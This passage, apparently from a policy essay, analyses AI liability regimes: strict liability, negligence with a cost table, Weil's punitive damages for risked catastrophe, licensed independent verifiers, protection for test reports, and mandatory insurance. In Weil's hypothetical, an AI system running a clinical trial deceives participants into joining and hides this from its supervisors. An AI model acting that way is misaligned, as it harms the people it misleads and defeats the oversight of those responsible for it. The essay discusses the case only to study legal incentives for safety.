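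Weil replies that the government can reward benefits to outsiders with grants, tax credits and prizes, and that Congress already spends billions this way. He sees no reason to give companies a second, badly targeted subsidy by letting them avoid paying for the injuries they cause. If a company can reduce its risks without losing much of the benefit, liability mainly encourages it to do so.

Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change this decision. A pharmacy chain with a $10 million grant still loses $1 whenever it answers the question. Only a payment of more than $1 for each such answer would help, and officials would have to know which answers deserved it. He is right about free services that answer almost any question. His objection is weaker when a company can raise its price, because customers who value an answer at $7 would pay the extra dollar.

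Strict liability also leaves companies with reasons to avoid evidence, because victims still have to prove which model hurt them and evidence of recklessness can increase what a jury awards. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer can make itself harder to sue by letting anyone download its model, although that is the riskier choice. A jury in a negligence case can treat that choice as careless, but under strict liability carelessness doesn't affect whether the developer is liable.

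### Harm larger than the company

A company cannot pay more in damages than it owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion in damage. The developer can choose among three safety programs, and the table also shows what each choice would mean under strict liability.

| Safety program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to others | Expected loss of the developer's assets |
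|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive program is best for society as a whole, but the basic program is cheapest for the developer. The basic program costs the developer $60 million in total, compared with $75 million for the advanced program and $205 million for the comprehensive one.

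Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer better incentives, since a careful company may escape liability. His figures only partly support this. If courts accepted the advanced program as reasonable care, the developer would choose it, because spending $50 million and owing nothing is better than facing $60 million in costs. But the Hand formula requires the comprehensive program, because it costs an extra $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected harm. The developer would then have to spend $200 million to avoid a loss of at most $100 million, so it would keep the basic program and take the risk. The example supports his case for regulation better than his case for negligence.

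Weil's solution is to make companies pay before a catastrophe happens, when they still have the money. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, deceives people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion:

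0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as compensation, so the company would pay for the disaster it risked.

Weil acknowledges serious legal obstacles. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts distrust awards far above the compensation. In his example the punitive award is 200 times the compensation, while the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. He also concedes that the method fails if catastrophes are unlikely to be preceded by near misses. Even when they are likely to be, the award may be too small. If only one in ten such deployments led to a near miss, the company would pay an average of $200 million per deployment for a risk with an expected harm of $2 billion. A jury would have to award $20 billion to make up the difference, which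 many companies could not pay.

Under the proposal, courts would also have to judge a company's tests, which strict liability was supposed to make unnecessary. To decide whether the chance of catastrophe was 0.2% or 0.002%, a jury would need to know what those tests had shown. Weil argues that jurors would at least know more than a regulator does beforehand, because they would have seen how the system failed. But an internal report that estimated the risk at 0.2% could cost the company $2 billion, which gives it a strong reason not to write one. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Weil agrees that companies might eliminate the near misses without making a catastrophe much less likely. He would therefore base the award heavily on how much preventing that kind of near miss also reduces the risk of catastrophe.

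### Independent verification

Fathom would keep testing as the measure of care but have experts judge the testing. A juror might have to decide which evaluations a company should have run ten years earlier, when the field was new. By then, other companies would learn little from the verdict about what to do next.

Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* proposes that a state or the federal government set safety goals and license private *independent verification organizations* to develop ways to measure whether companies meet them. Companies would volunteer for certification, and a state could reward them with protection from lawsuits. The builder, the tester and the standard-setter would be separate bodies, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Fathom reports that Virginia ordered a study of the idea in April 2026 (Fathom, 2026) and that Connecticut's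 legislature later passed a bill with a voluntary pilot program.

A good verifier would make it much harder to run tests for show, because it would choose the questions itself, and any competent pharmacist on its staff would include kidney disease. But a chain that preferred not to know about risks could choose not to apply. Compulsory assessment would remove that option, and the FRONTIER Act would require such assessment for the largest developers. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a senior OpenAI executive has endorsed mandatory outside reviews.

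It also matters who hires the tester. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* says that safety claims about AI still depend on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, suggests how much this can distort results. In a 2013 paper, Esther Duflo and colleagues reported on their work with 473 factories. For a randomly chosen group, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of the readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their emissions. Because the experiment made these changes together, it does not show how much payment alone mattered, but a state could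 adopt all of them for AI verifiers.

Fathom relies instead on competition and on the government's power to revoke a verifier's license. In its statement on the FRONTIER Act, Fathom praises the bill for letting the government do this when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". The threat of losing its license would discipline a verifier of pharmacy assistants fairly well, because injuries would reveal its mistakes within months, but a verifier of catastrophic risks could be careless for years before anything happened. In the meantime, developers could choose whichever verifier scrutinized them least.

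The legal reward also affects who makes the final decision. Citizen Portal reports that a witness told an Ohio committee about a draft provision giving verified developers a rebuttable presumption in court. A patient could still rebut it by showing that the verifier had overlooked kidney disease. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

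### Protecting honest test reports

A legislature could reduce the penalty for looking for risks by limiting how plaintiffs may use a company's own findings. American evidence law already sets a similar limit for repairs. If the chain corrects its assistant after an accident, a plaintiff generally cannot use the correction to prove that the chain was careless. However, many courts protect only the repair, not the investigation that led to it.

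A 2005 federal law gives medicine a broader protection. Hospitals can send error reports to patient safety organizations, which pool and study them. Malpractice plaintiffs generally cannot obtain those reports, though they can still get their own medical records. A similar law for AI would let the chain tell the developer and other pharmacies about its twelve dangerous answers without having to give the report to plaintiffs.

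But those twelve answers may be the patient's best evidence that the chain knew of the danger and launched anyway. The protection should therefore depend on what the firm did next. A law could protect a report if the firm promptly sent it to a regulator and either corrected the fault or withdrew the service, and remove the protection if the firm carried on. Transcripts of actual customers' conversations should stay available as evidence either way. The jury would still judge the firm's care by its testing, but would not see some of the evidence that would otherwise discourage firms from looking for risks.

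A 2010 study by Allen Kachalia and colleagues gives some reason to think that companies exaggerate the cost of openness. It compared the years before and after the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The study had no control group, and claims may also have been falling elsewhere in Michigan. It also didn't measure how many errors staff reported, so it isn't direct evidence that legal protection makes people report more.

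### Insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models. To deploy a model, a developer would have to convince an insurer that it was safe enough to cover, or convince investors to put up the money themselves. The insurer would judge the tests before release, with its own money at stake.

This could work well for the pharmacy chain. Under strict liability, testing reduces expected injury costs from $2 million a year to $1 million, so an insurer could offer a much lower premium to chains that spend the $300,000 on testing. Because the insurer would see claims from many chains, it could also learn about the kidney error before any one of them did. However, it would have to require tests. A chain may lose its coverage if it hides a known fault, but it can truthfully say it knows of none if it never looked.

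Insurers may find general-purpose models much harder to price. Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that the insurance available will help determine how much liability it is reasonable to impose. Weil would rather keep full liability, even if some developers then could not deploy their models. He rejects a liability cap like the one the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 gave nuclear power companies. Developers would get the cap in exchange for following safety rules, and he argues that nobody can yet write rules that would make advanced AI safe.

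A limited insurance policy would still improve the $5 billion developer's incentives. If the developer and its insurer together stood to lose $15 billion, reducing the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5% would save them $75 million, so the advanced program would be worth its extra $40 million. The comprehensive program would save them another $60 million but cost another $150 million. It would pay for itself only if they had at least $37.5 billion at stake.
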